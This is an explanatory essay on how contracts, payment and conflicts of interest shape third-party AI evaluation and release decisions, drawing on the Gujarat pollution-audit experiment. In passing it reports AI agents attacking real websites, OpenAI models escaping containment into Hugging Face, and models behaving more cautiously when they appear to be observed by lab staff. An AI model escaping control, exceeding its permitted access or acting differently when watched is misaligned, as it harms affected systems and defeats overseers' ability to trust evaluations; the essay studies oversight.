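# Contracts and incentives for third-party AI evaluation and release decisions

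## What outside evaluators do and who decides on release

In third-party AI evaluation, a company that has trained an AI model (the developer) lets an outside organisation (the external evaluator) test the model or examine the company's safety practices, and report what it finds. The developer also decides whether to release the model. Evaluators measure what a model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology, look for behaviour that nobody asked for, and try to break the safeguards against misuse. Much of this work concerns models that the public cannot yet use, so an evaluator needs the developer's consent before it can start. The two sides sign a contract, called the engagement agreement, that settles payment, access, time and publication.

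For several years, third-party AI evaluation was a specialist trade that drew little public notice. That changed in the summer of 2026, after AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside his company. By the end of the month, executives of six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with an external auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that these promises left open who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and how they would report.

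### From finished candidate to public release

Testing before release starts with a candidate model, a version that the developer would ship if testing found no reason not to. The developer then follows its safety framework, the rules it has published on which capabilities require which safeguards. Such frameworks typically have two stages, according to a report on outside assessments by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers. The developer's staff first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold, for example whether it could substantially help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, such as making the model decline certain requests, test whether these work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification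 and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank on AI auditing, describes a cycle of tests and fixes that continues until the developer decides. The developer often publishes a system card with the release. This report on the model includes test results, but often gives little detail on how the testers obtained them.

Outside evaluators can take part at several points in this process. During capability testing, they may re-run the developer's own tests to check the results. Repeating every test is expensive, so evaluators more commonly pick results that are surprising or close to a threshold, such as a reported score just short of the danger line for autonomous AI research. The Frontier Model Forum reports that re-runs often reveal subtle but important faults, such as errors in the original test code or scores that shift when someone rewords a prompt slightly.

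An evaluator can also review the design of the tests without running them. A "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model tries to break into a practice system, may measure real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. A quiz on pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology and give little evidence of whether the model could help make a weapon. Reviewers who read only the design will miss errors that appear when the tests run. The most independent capability work is open-ended, with the evaluator using its own methods and choosing what to look for.

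Outside evaluators can test a developer's safeguards by trying to get harmful output from the model with the techniques a malicious user would use. They call this adversarial testing.

Closer to the release decision, an evaluator may review the developer's risk report, in which the developer argues from its test results to a conclusion such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The reviewer checks each step of the argument for weaknesses. Developers may treat a failure to find danger as proof that none exists, cite only favourable results, or underestimate attackers' skill. Such a review catches gaps that testing alone might miss, but a reviewer who only reads how the safeguards should work has little chance of discovering a new way around them.

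Evaluators also work after something has gone wrong. When OpenAI's models escaped containment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI software, OpenAI enlisted two employees of the non-profit METR and a contractor to prepare a report on the incident. METR said it accepted no payment for the report.

A clean evaluation result is weaker evidence that a system is safe to release than it looks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test setting. There is also some evidence that the test setting itself changes the results. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors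 keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which researchers at the non-profit Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied only who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their written reasoning longer. The effects were small on average, so they are no reason to discard test results. Mallen himself thinks evaluations have produced strong evidence that current systems do not pursue long-term goals beyond the task at hand.

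### Evaluation and audit

People use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but the difference matters when a developer cites outside testing to support a release. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more broadly, as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor would look at how the company protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and how its managers make safety decisions, because all of these can lead to harm even if a model is never released to the public.

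METR's staff had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, while they were still part of the Alignment Research Center, and to Anthropic's Claude. Some observers took this work for an audit, but METR replied that it had audited neither model. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform deployment. The testers of GPT-4 could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and solve problems better.

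Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the proposal, an AAL-2 audit would reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and differences between stated policy and actual behaviour. Auditors at AAL-3 would rely even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out materially significant deception, after years of continuous auditing with full access to internal information. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier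 developers start with AAL-1 and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2.

There is no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people. Documents and data are not enough, he said, because an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none.

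### Who the evaluators are

Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for government-licensed verification bodies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the best known are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests what models can do in biology and has assessed several before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, another small group, tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Transluce builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave.

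Governments run their own evaluators, such as the British institute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, works on common methods of measurement. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance that also covers third-party evaluators.

Commercial firms are the evaluators that have most recently come to public attention. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Accenture, a consulting firm, is much larger. In September, Anthropic hired Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, to work inside Anthropic.

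New funding alone will not produce qualified evaluators. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since nobody can audit work they do not understand. Few people have this expertise, and many of them have worked for the companies they would evaluate. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with a past tie to a developer would make evaluators more independent but might leave very few who are competent to do the job.

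### The developer decides, and controls access

The developer normally decides whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes and governance rather than replace them. Under its own safety framework, the developer sets the thresholds, commissions the tests and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An evaluator can report a danger but cannot stop a release unless a contract or law gives it that power.

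The developer also controls the access that an evaluator needs. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, stating that safety claims rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. This is accurate for private evaluation, but "entirely" is too strong for the whole field because government institutes also test models.

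Refusing fees does not remove this dependence. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, yet it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want to be let back in. Her account is second-hand and names nobody, but it matches what METR has written about its own position.

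Much therefore turns on the engagement agreement, and its terms fall into four groups:

- Payment terms settle who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and whether the money depends on the result.
- Access terms cover the version of the model that the evaluator receives, the information and staff it can consult, and the number of days it has.
- Publication terms determine what the evaluator may say in public, and what the developer may review or remove beforehand.
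- Release terms, which an agreement may lack altogether, tie the developer's decision to the evaluation, for instance through a delay if the evaluator finds a serious hazard.

The nearest thing to a common template is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum is a network of evaluation organisations whose public launch Transluce hosted in San Diego. The standard is about 19 pages long and combines minimum conditions, such as the developer having no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, with a checklist on which the evaluator discloses how it worked and what conflicts of interest it had. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three had speakers at the launch, so the standard has not yet spread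 far beyond the organisations involved with the forum from the start. Nobody enforces it. SecureBio disclosed on its checklist that it had less time with Astra than the standard describes as often necessary, and the evaluation went ahead in reduced form. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, and so misses a pending job offer or a consulting contract that has just ended.

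### An invented case

An example with invented organizations and figures shows what each side has at stake. A developer plans to release a model 30 business days (six weeks) after the candidate is ready, and each week of delay costs it $100 million. It pays $1 million to an evaluator whose annual budget is $8 million.

The fee is an eighth of the hypothetical evaluator's yearly budget, so losing this client would hurt. It is a minor expense for the hypothetical developer, which loses $20 million, twenty times the fee, for each business day of delay. A finding can cost the developer far more than the fee, depending heavily on when it arrives. Suppose the evaluator discovers a hazard that takes 15 business days to repair and retest. If it reports the hazard on day 10, the developer finishes on day 25 and releases on schedule. If it reports the hazard on day 28, the developer finishes on day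 43 and must either delay the release by 13 business days, at a cost of $260 million, or release the model with the hazard unrepaired.

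## Payment terms and the pressure on an evaluator to please

In the hypothetical case, a late finding could cost the developer 260 times the evaluator's fee. The developer therefore has good reason to prefer a mild report, and the evaluator is aware of this.

An evaluator is under less pressure to please if the developer owes the fee whatever the evaluation finds. The AEF-1 standard requires this, and Brundage and colleagues endorse the rule but say it is not sufficient. The contract fixes the fee for the current evaluation but usually doesn't guarantee the evaluator another one. Because developers take part voluntarily, a developer that disliked a report can invite someone else next time without giving a reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

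Some of the clearest evidence of the pressure to please companies comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that takes no fee. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its staff wrote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller judgements along the way. Each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting passages that companies wanted removed, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

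METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful independent evaluator might also drop a claim it could not defend. The admission covers one project by one organisation, but METR had little to gain by publishing it, which makes it more credible than a general assurance of independence. It describes an effect on tone and completeness, where readers would find it hardest to notice.

### When softening a finding pays

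A small calculation shows which terms of an agreement matter most. Suppose an evaluator has found a hazard and can either report it frankly or soften it, for instance by giving it a lower severity rating or leaving it out. A frank report may cost the evaluator its access to the developer's future models. A softened one may damage its reputation if the hazard comes to light later. Looking only at the evaluator's own gains and losses, softening pays when:

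(chance of losing access) × (value of access) > (chance that the missed hazard comes to light) × (reputational loss)

The chance of losing access means the increase in that chance caused by a frank report. The value of access includes future fees, free use of models, and research the evaluator could not do without it.

In the invented case, a frank report gives the evaluator a 20% chance of losing access worth $3 million, an expected cost of $0.6 million. If the evaluator softens its account of the hazard, there is a 5% chance that the hazard comes to light and causes a reputational loss of $5 million, an expected cost of $0.25 million. The expected cost of softening is therefore $0.35 million lower, even though the fee for this evaluation is safe either way.

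If the agreement instead guarantees access for several years, and the developer can withdraw it only for a proven breach of security or confidentiality, the chance of losing access falls from 20% to 2%. The expected cost of frankness drops to $0.06 million, well below $0.25 million, so the frank report becomes the better choice.

The guarantee would be enough even if a determined developer could sometimes get around it, because with the other hypothetical figures unchanged, the two sides balance when the chance of losing access is about 8%. To have the same effect, the chance that a missed hazard comes to light would have to rise from 5% to more than 12%, or the reputational loss from $5 million to more than $12 million, which is one and a half times the evaluator's annual budget. A contract can also set the length of access directly, whereas neither party controls whether someone else will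 later discover the hazard.

A guarantee has weaknesses too. The evaluator again faces pressure to please the developer as renewal approaches, so the parties should agree on an extension well before the last evaluation. A guarantee also makes it hard for a developer to drop an evaluator whose work is poor. Allowing dismissal for incompetence would solve this only if someone other than the developer judges the evaluator's competence.

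### What the calculation leaves out

The largest factor the calculation omits is professional integrity. Many people test AI models for dangers because they take those dangers seriously, and it would be odd to assume that they would hide one for $0.35 million. The calculation shows when softening would be profitable but does not predict that anyone will do it.

An evaluator's integrity probably protects better against deliberate suppression of findings than against a gradual drift towards pleasing the client. Brundage and colleagues warn of "conscious or unconscious bias" towards outcomes that suit the client when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. An evaluation involves many small decisions, such as whether a worrying transcript is typical or whether a disputed sentence is worth another week of argument. An honest evaluator can settle each one in the client's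 favour without deciding to mislead. METR's account of its own choices fits this pattern better than one of evaluators selling favourable results.

The calculation also assumes that the developer dislikes bad news. Some developers will want to hear about a hazard before the public does, so they may prefer a tough evaluator. Others may find an alarming result useful as publicity. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers have used "somewhat scary capability results" to their advantage by choosing who gets access and which results to feature in system cards. He worries that this will lead people to suspect evaluators of collaborating with developers. If he is right, an evaluator that wants to please may overstate what a model can do. The incentive is less likely to apply to findings that a safeguard fails or that managers ignored their own rules, since these make a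 developer look careless rather than powerful.

Reputation may also matter more to some evaluators than to others. A donor-funded group that misses a serious hazard may lose its donors. A commercial firm whose clients are all developers may lose less from the same mistake, because some clients might not mind a reputation for leniency.

Finally, neither side of the inequality includes the harm that the hazard would do to people. Whether a flaw could injure thousands or embarrass a few affects the calculation only through the evaluator's reputation. Even an evaluator whose incentives favour frankness therefore has less reason to report a flaw than the public would want.

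### No fee and free model use

METR takes no payment from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and a small part comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, which prevents the companies from funding it through their staff.

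To see how far refusing fees helps, suppose that $2 million of the $3 million in the invented case consists of future fees. An evaluator that took no fees would then have $1 million at stake, and the expected cost of frankness would fall to $0.2 million, just under the $0.25 million cost of softening. The remaining $1 million is the value of access to models that outsiders cannot see. Much of METR's work seems to depend on such access. METR marks 19 of the 22 entries in its list of risk assessments as partnerships with companies. The other three concern models that anyone can download and test without permission, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

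Donations bring different problems. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for a field that needs to grow. Donors can also have strong views about AI, and an evaluator that depends on a few of them may feel some pressure to find what they expect. That pressure could produce alarming findings as easily as reassuring ones.

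Free model use is a payment in kind. METR reports that it receives "significant free tokens" from AI companies, tokens being the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. Some free use is hard to object to, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and charging for this would make the most thorough evaluators pay the most. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, which goes beyond what any single evaluation requires, and an evaluator would miss that benefit if the relationship ended.

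An engagement agreement could require the developer to supply whatever the evaluation needed, and require the evaluator either to pay the normal price for everything else or to publish the value of what it received. Publishing the value would let readers judge whether it was a few thousand dollars or a substantial part of the evaluator's budget.

### Cost recovery and market fees

SecureBio asks for-profit firms to cover the cost of running the assessment in some engagements and accepts no funding in others. It discloses funding, or the lack of it, in every public report, and does not allow any developer financial or organisational control over its assessments.

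An evaluator that only recovers its costs loses less when a client leaves, because it gives up no profit. It still loses income, though, and the costs covered normally include the salaries of staff it wants to keep. The agreement also has to say which costs count. Computing and staff hours are easy to attribute to one evaluation, but rent, management and the development of new tests are not, and charging a client a generous share of these can turn cost recovery into ordinary income. SecureBio's policy of disclosure in each report is useful because its practice varies between engagements. It would be more useful if the reports also stated the amount paid, which the published commitment does not expressly cover.

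Other evaluators charge a full commercial price. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for fair market value. It wants evaluation to develop like larger, established industries, and believes that evaluators should receive fair compensation, at least until other mechanisms become promising. Higher fees can weaken an evaluator's independence by making each client harder to lose, but they can also strengthen it by allowing the evaluator to build up savings. An evaluator that could survive a year without its largest client can risk annoying that client.

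Apollo Research also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This addresses a problem that cost recovery does not, because an evaluator could run its tests at cost while hoping that the same developer would give a much larger grant to another of the evaluator's programmes. The engagement agreement would not show the connection.

METR and Apollo Research take almost opposite positions on which tie to avoid. METR accepts free model use but no fees, while Apollo Research accepts fees but no side grants. Both positions are coherent, but there is little evidence on which leads to franker reports. Brundage and colleagues say there is limited empirical evidence on alternatives to payment by the audited company. They decline to recommend a particular payment model, but want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

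When a developer does pay a fee, the payment date affects how much pressure it can put on the evaluator. Suppose that half of the $1 million in the invented case is due on delivery of the final report. The developer still holds $500,000 of the fee in the last days, while the two sides argue about the draft. Paying a flat fee in full before testing begins removes this source of pressure. The developer then bears the risk that the work arrives late or incomplete, and it can reasonably ask for a refund for any work the evaluator did not carry out. The refund should depend only on missing work, not on the findings.

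### Contingent fees and forfeits

A contingent fee is a payment whose size or existence depends on the result. SecureBio and Apollo Research both refuse such fees, because a bonus for a clean result adds directly to the cost of a frank report. For the invented evaluator with guaranteed access, a frank report has an expected cost of $60,000 and a softened one $250,000. If the developer adds a $200,000 bonus for a clean result, one-fifth of the fee, the expected cost of a frank report rises to $260,000 and softening is again the cheaper choice, despite the guarantee.

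Ordinary contract language can reward an evaluator for favorable findings, even though few developers would offer an explicit bonus for a favorable report. A completion payment tied to the launch date depends on the result if an adverse finding would delay the launch. So does a follow-on contract that starts only when the model ships. Making the fee payable on the developer's "acceptance" of the report is risky if the contract lets the developer reject a report because it disagrees with the contents. Anyone checking an agreement for contingent pay should ask whether the evaluator would receive the same amount on the same date if it found a severe problem.

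A contingent fee can also reward finding hazards, as when software companies pay outsiders for each security flaw they report. This method suits flaws that a company can reproduce and confirm, such as a sequence of prompts that reliably defeats a safeguard, but it suits an overall judgement of risk much less well. An evaluator paid per finding earns more by reporting one weakness as five, or by presenting a doubtful result as a serious one. A developer could pay such rewards in a separate exercise, and not to the people who judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

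Another option is to make the evaluator forfeit a sum if it misses a hazard. This raises the expected cost of softening, but the evaluator pays only if the hazard comes to light. If the invented evaluator stands to lose its whole $1 million fee, the expected cost rises from $0.25 million to 0.05 × $6 million, or $0.3 million. That is still half of the $0.6 million that frankness costs without guaranteed access. For softening to cost more than frankness, the forfeit would have to exceed $7 million, close to the evaluator's entire annual budget. A large consulting firm could accept such a term, but a small non-profit could not, so forfeits would tend to push the best-known specialists out of the work.

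A forfeit for missed hazards would punish an honest miss as severely as a dishonest one, and even excellent testing misses things. The parties would have to agree on whether the hazard was present during testing or appeared later, after the developer gave the model new tools. Evaluators would be tempted to list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. They would also have a reason to deny their own mistakes. SecureBio, for example, promises to publish corrections when it finds errors in its reports, and under a forfeit each correction could cost it money.

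A narrower forfeit looks more workable. The evaluator could lose money for concealing a result or for not running the tests it had agreed to run, and records of the work could show whether it had done either. It would not lose money for failing to foresee a new kind of attack.

In all of these arrangements, the developer still provides the money or the access. Insurers, regulators or a common fund could pay the evaluator instead.

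### Who funds the evaluations that developers cite

The rules of individual evaluators give little idea of how money flows across the field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outside organisations carried out the other 166 or so.

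There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in the system cards of different developers. Some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the money, and the funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce.

This concentration of funding matters because an evaluator with few possible funders has more to lose from offending any one of them, but it is weak evidence that funders actually influence results. Few institutions have an interest in paying for tests of frontier AI, so the same funders would probably recur even if none of them ever commented on a result. Finding out whether money changes results would require a different kind of study, such as comparing reports on the same model by evaluators with different sources of funding.

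The 68% figure needs similar care because it describes what developers chose to cite. The researchers caution that they could see only the parts of the network that evaluators and funders disclose. Such a count misses some outside work because developers do not always name the third parties that test their models. It also gives a quick run of a standard test the same weight as a month-long investigation.

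System cards also miss tests that outsiders publish on their own. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study of evaluations covering matters such as bias, privacy and labour, drew on 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources, and found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial. Social impacts are a different subject from hacking or biological weapons, so the two studies' figures cannot be combined. But the second study shows that a good deal of outside evaluation is published outside the documents that developers release. The 68% is therefore best read as the internal share of the evidence that developers present with their models, which is the evidence most readers of a release announcement will see.

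### Limits on revenue from one client

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit firms avoid depending on any single client for a material share of their revenue. A share is material when an observer could reasonably see it as a threat to the auditor's independence. Other fields often set a numerical threshold, typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

In the invented case, the developer supplies $1 million of the evaluator's $8 million budget, or 12.5%, which is within a 15% limit but over a 10% one. To meet the stricter limit without cutting its fee, the evaluator would need another $2 million a year from other sources.

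Even this result depends on which income the parties count. The benchmarks refer to fees, while a non-profit's budget may consist largely of donations. If $5 million of the $8 million came from donors, the evaluator's fee income would be $3 million and the developer would account for a third of it. An agreement with a revenue limit should specify whether the limit applies to fee income or total income. Counting donations is defensible because they make an evaluator less dependent on its clients, but it makes the developer's share look much smaller.

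An evaluator that lives entirely on fees needs at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each client's share of its income within a 15% limit, and ten to stay within a 10% limit. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold than other fields use. They also note that an evaluator could stay under a limit more easily by working for other AI companies or by doing work other than auditing.

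Revenue limits also don't address non-financial pressure. METR receives no income from developers and would pass any such test, yet it has described in detail how its need for good relationships affected its work. A very large firm, meanwhile, can earn millions from a developer without coming near 10% of its revenue.

### Consulting for the same client

Large firms pose a further difficulty because they often sell other services to the companies they assess. Accenture, for instance, already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic when it agreed to supply embedded evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance work and other work such as consulting. They cite precedents in European aviation certification and in the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

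One reason for a boundary between consulting and evaluation is that consulting income gives an evaluator more to lose if the client is unhappy. Another is that a firm may later have to judge its own advice on a developer's safeguards.

A ban on paid consulting addresses financial pressure on evaluators better than it addresses the problem of evaluators reviewing their own work. METR advises developers on their safety frameworks, and its early work helped establish the idea, now adopted by many developers, that safeguards should grow with measured capabilities. Because METR accepts no funding from these companies, a ban on selling consulting would not affect this work. METR may still find it awkward to conclude that a policy of a kind it helped design is inadequate.

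The boundary between evaluating a safeguard and helping to build it is also hard to draw within a single evaluation. A tester who finds a way past a safeguard will usually have some idea of how to fix it, and forbidding any discussion of repairs would reduce safety. A sensible agreement would let the evaluator explain its findings and retest the repair, but would exclude contracts to design or build the safeguard.

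### Shares, job moves and personal ties

Shares can tie an evaluator's staff to a developer more closely than fees do. If an employee of the evaluator owned $2 million of the developer's shares, and an adverse finding would lower their value by 5%, reporting it would cost the employee $100,000, even if the evaluator's payment terms were flawless.

Excluding every shareholder would rule out many experts in frontier AI, because they hold equity in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and should disclose indirect interests, such as a stake in a fund that owns its shares. Other members of the team may hold equity but must disclose it. Apollo Research goes further and excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it.

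A former employee may be unable to sell their shares at short notice, because many frontier AI companies are still private. People may also hold shares indirectly, since an ordinary pension invested in a stock index may include several AI developers. A rule that treated such a pension like a large block of employee shares would disqualify people for no good reason.

Job moves create similar conflicts. Evaluators who recently left a developer may have to judge their friends' work or their own, and those who hope to join one have a reason not to offend it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, which require people to wait before moving from a developer to an evaluator or the reverse. The rule should also cover pending job offers, which Bak-Coleman found missing from AEF-1.

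The usual objection to strict rules is that experts are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, roughly 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research. A two-year ban on former developer staff would also last long enough for their knowledge to go out of date.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee of a developer could still work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, while someone without the same conflict leads the evaluation. The lead auditor could, however, act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this can happen under any conflict rules, and they recommend requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

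Payment terms cannot remove some ties between evaluators and AI labs. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias". Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account but does not remove them.

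The shortage of experts is a good argument against long cooling-off periods for everyone and against excluding all shareholders. It is a much weaker argument against the other rules. An evaluator can refuse contingent fees, publish the amount of each payment and turn down side grants without disqualifying anyone. If the ban on equity applies only to the lead, each evaluation needs just one qualified person who holds none. An evaluator that cannot find such a person should say so in its report.

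## Letting someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator

An evaluator paid a fixed fee still has an incentive to please the developer so that it will be hired again. That incentive is weaker if someone else both chooses and pays the evaluator. The best evidence on the effects of this change comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

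Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Even so, factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

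Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly put about half of them on new terms for two years, and left the rest under the old system. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
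- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

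The accuracy payment depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements, not on whether the auditor found the factory clean or dirty.

Under the old system, false reporting was routine. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, often just below it. The new terms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories on the new terms, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

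Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group raise this estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit their influence. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where readings were slightly above it. Honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI developer may likewise ignore an accurate report if it faces no consequences for doing so.

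### What carries over to AI

The researchers introduced the new terms as a package because their sample was too small to test each part separately. The trial therefore cannot show whether central payment would work alone, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would. If factories could still choose their auditor, they would look for a lenient one whoever paid. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor at little risk. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay. Auditors at the factories on the new terms reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution just as accuracy pay began. But they all switched to it at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

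Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year, all trained to take the same standard samples. A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and one that is good at finding deceptive behaviour may know nothing about virology. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need this time to learn.

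Repeating a measurement would in one respect be easier for AI than for factory emissions, which change from day to day, because a developer can preserve the exact model that the first evaluator tested. But the results would be harder to interpret, because two competent testers can disagree about whether an answer gives dangerous help, and one may break a safeguard that the other couldn't simply because it had another week. Paying evaluators for accuracy would suit tests that a second team can re-run and score in the same way. Paying for accuracy in an overall judgement of risk would reward evaluators for guessing what the second team would think.

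Factories in Gujarat also had to be audited, and one that failed to submit a report risked closure. Evaluation is mostly voluntary for AI developers, so a company that dislikes its assigned evaluator can refuse to be evaluated. Anyone copying the Gujarat terms would have to find a substitute for the legal duty to be audited.

The table gives the usual form of six alternatives for AI, although the details vary between proposals.

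| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pool or levy | The fund's administrator | Developers, through the fund | The developer and the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | Developers, through a levy or a set fee | The regulator and the developer |
| Government institute | The government, which uses its own staff | Taxpayers | The government and the developer |
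| Customer payment | A customer or group of customers | The same customers | The customers who paid |
| Licensed verification | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | The developer | The developer, and the government where the licence requires it |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer and the developer |

### A common fund

Under a plan for an AI Assessment Fund that Tech Policy Press published in 2025, each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for evaluators, and select and pay them. Evaluators would also have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work. At the $1 million fee in the invented case, a $10 million contribution would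 cover ten evaluations.

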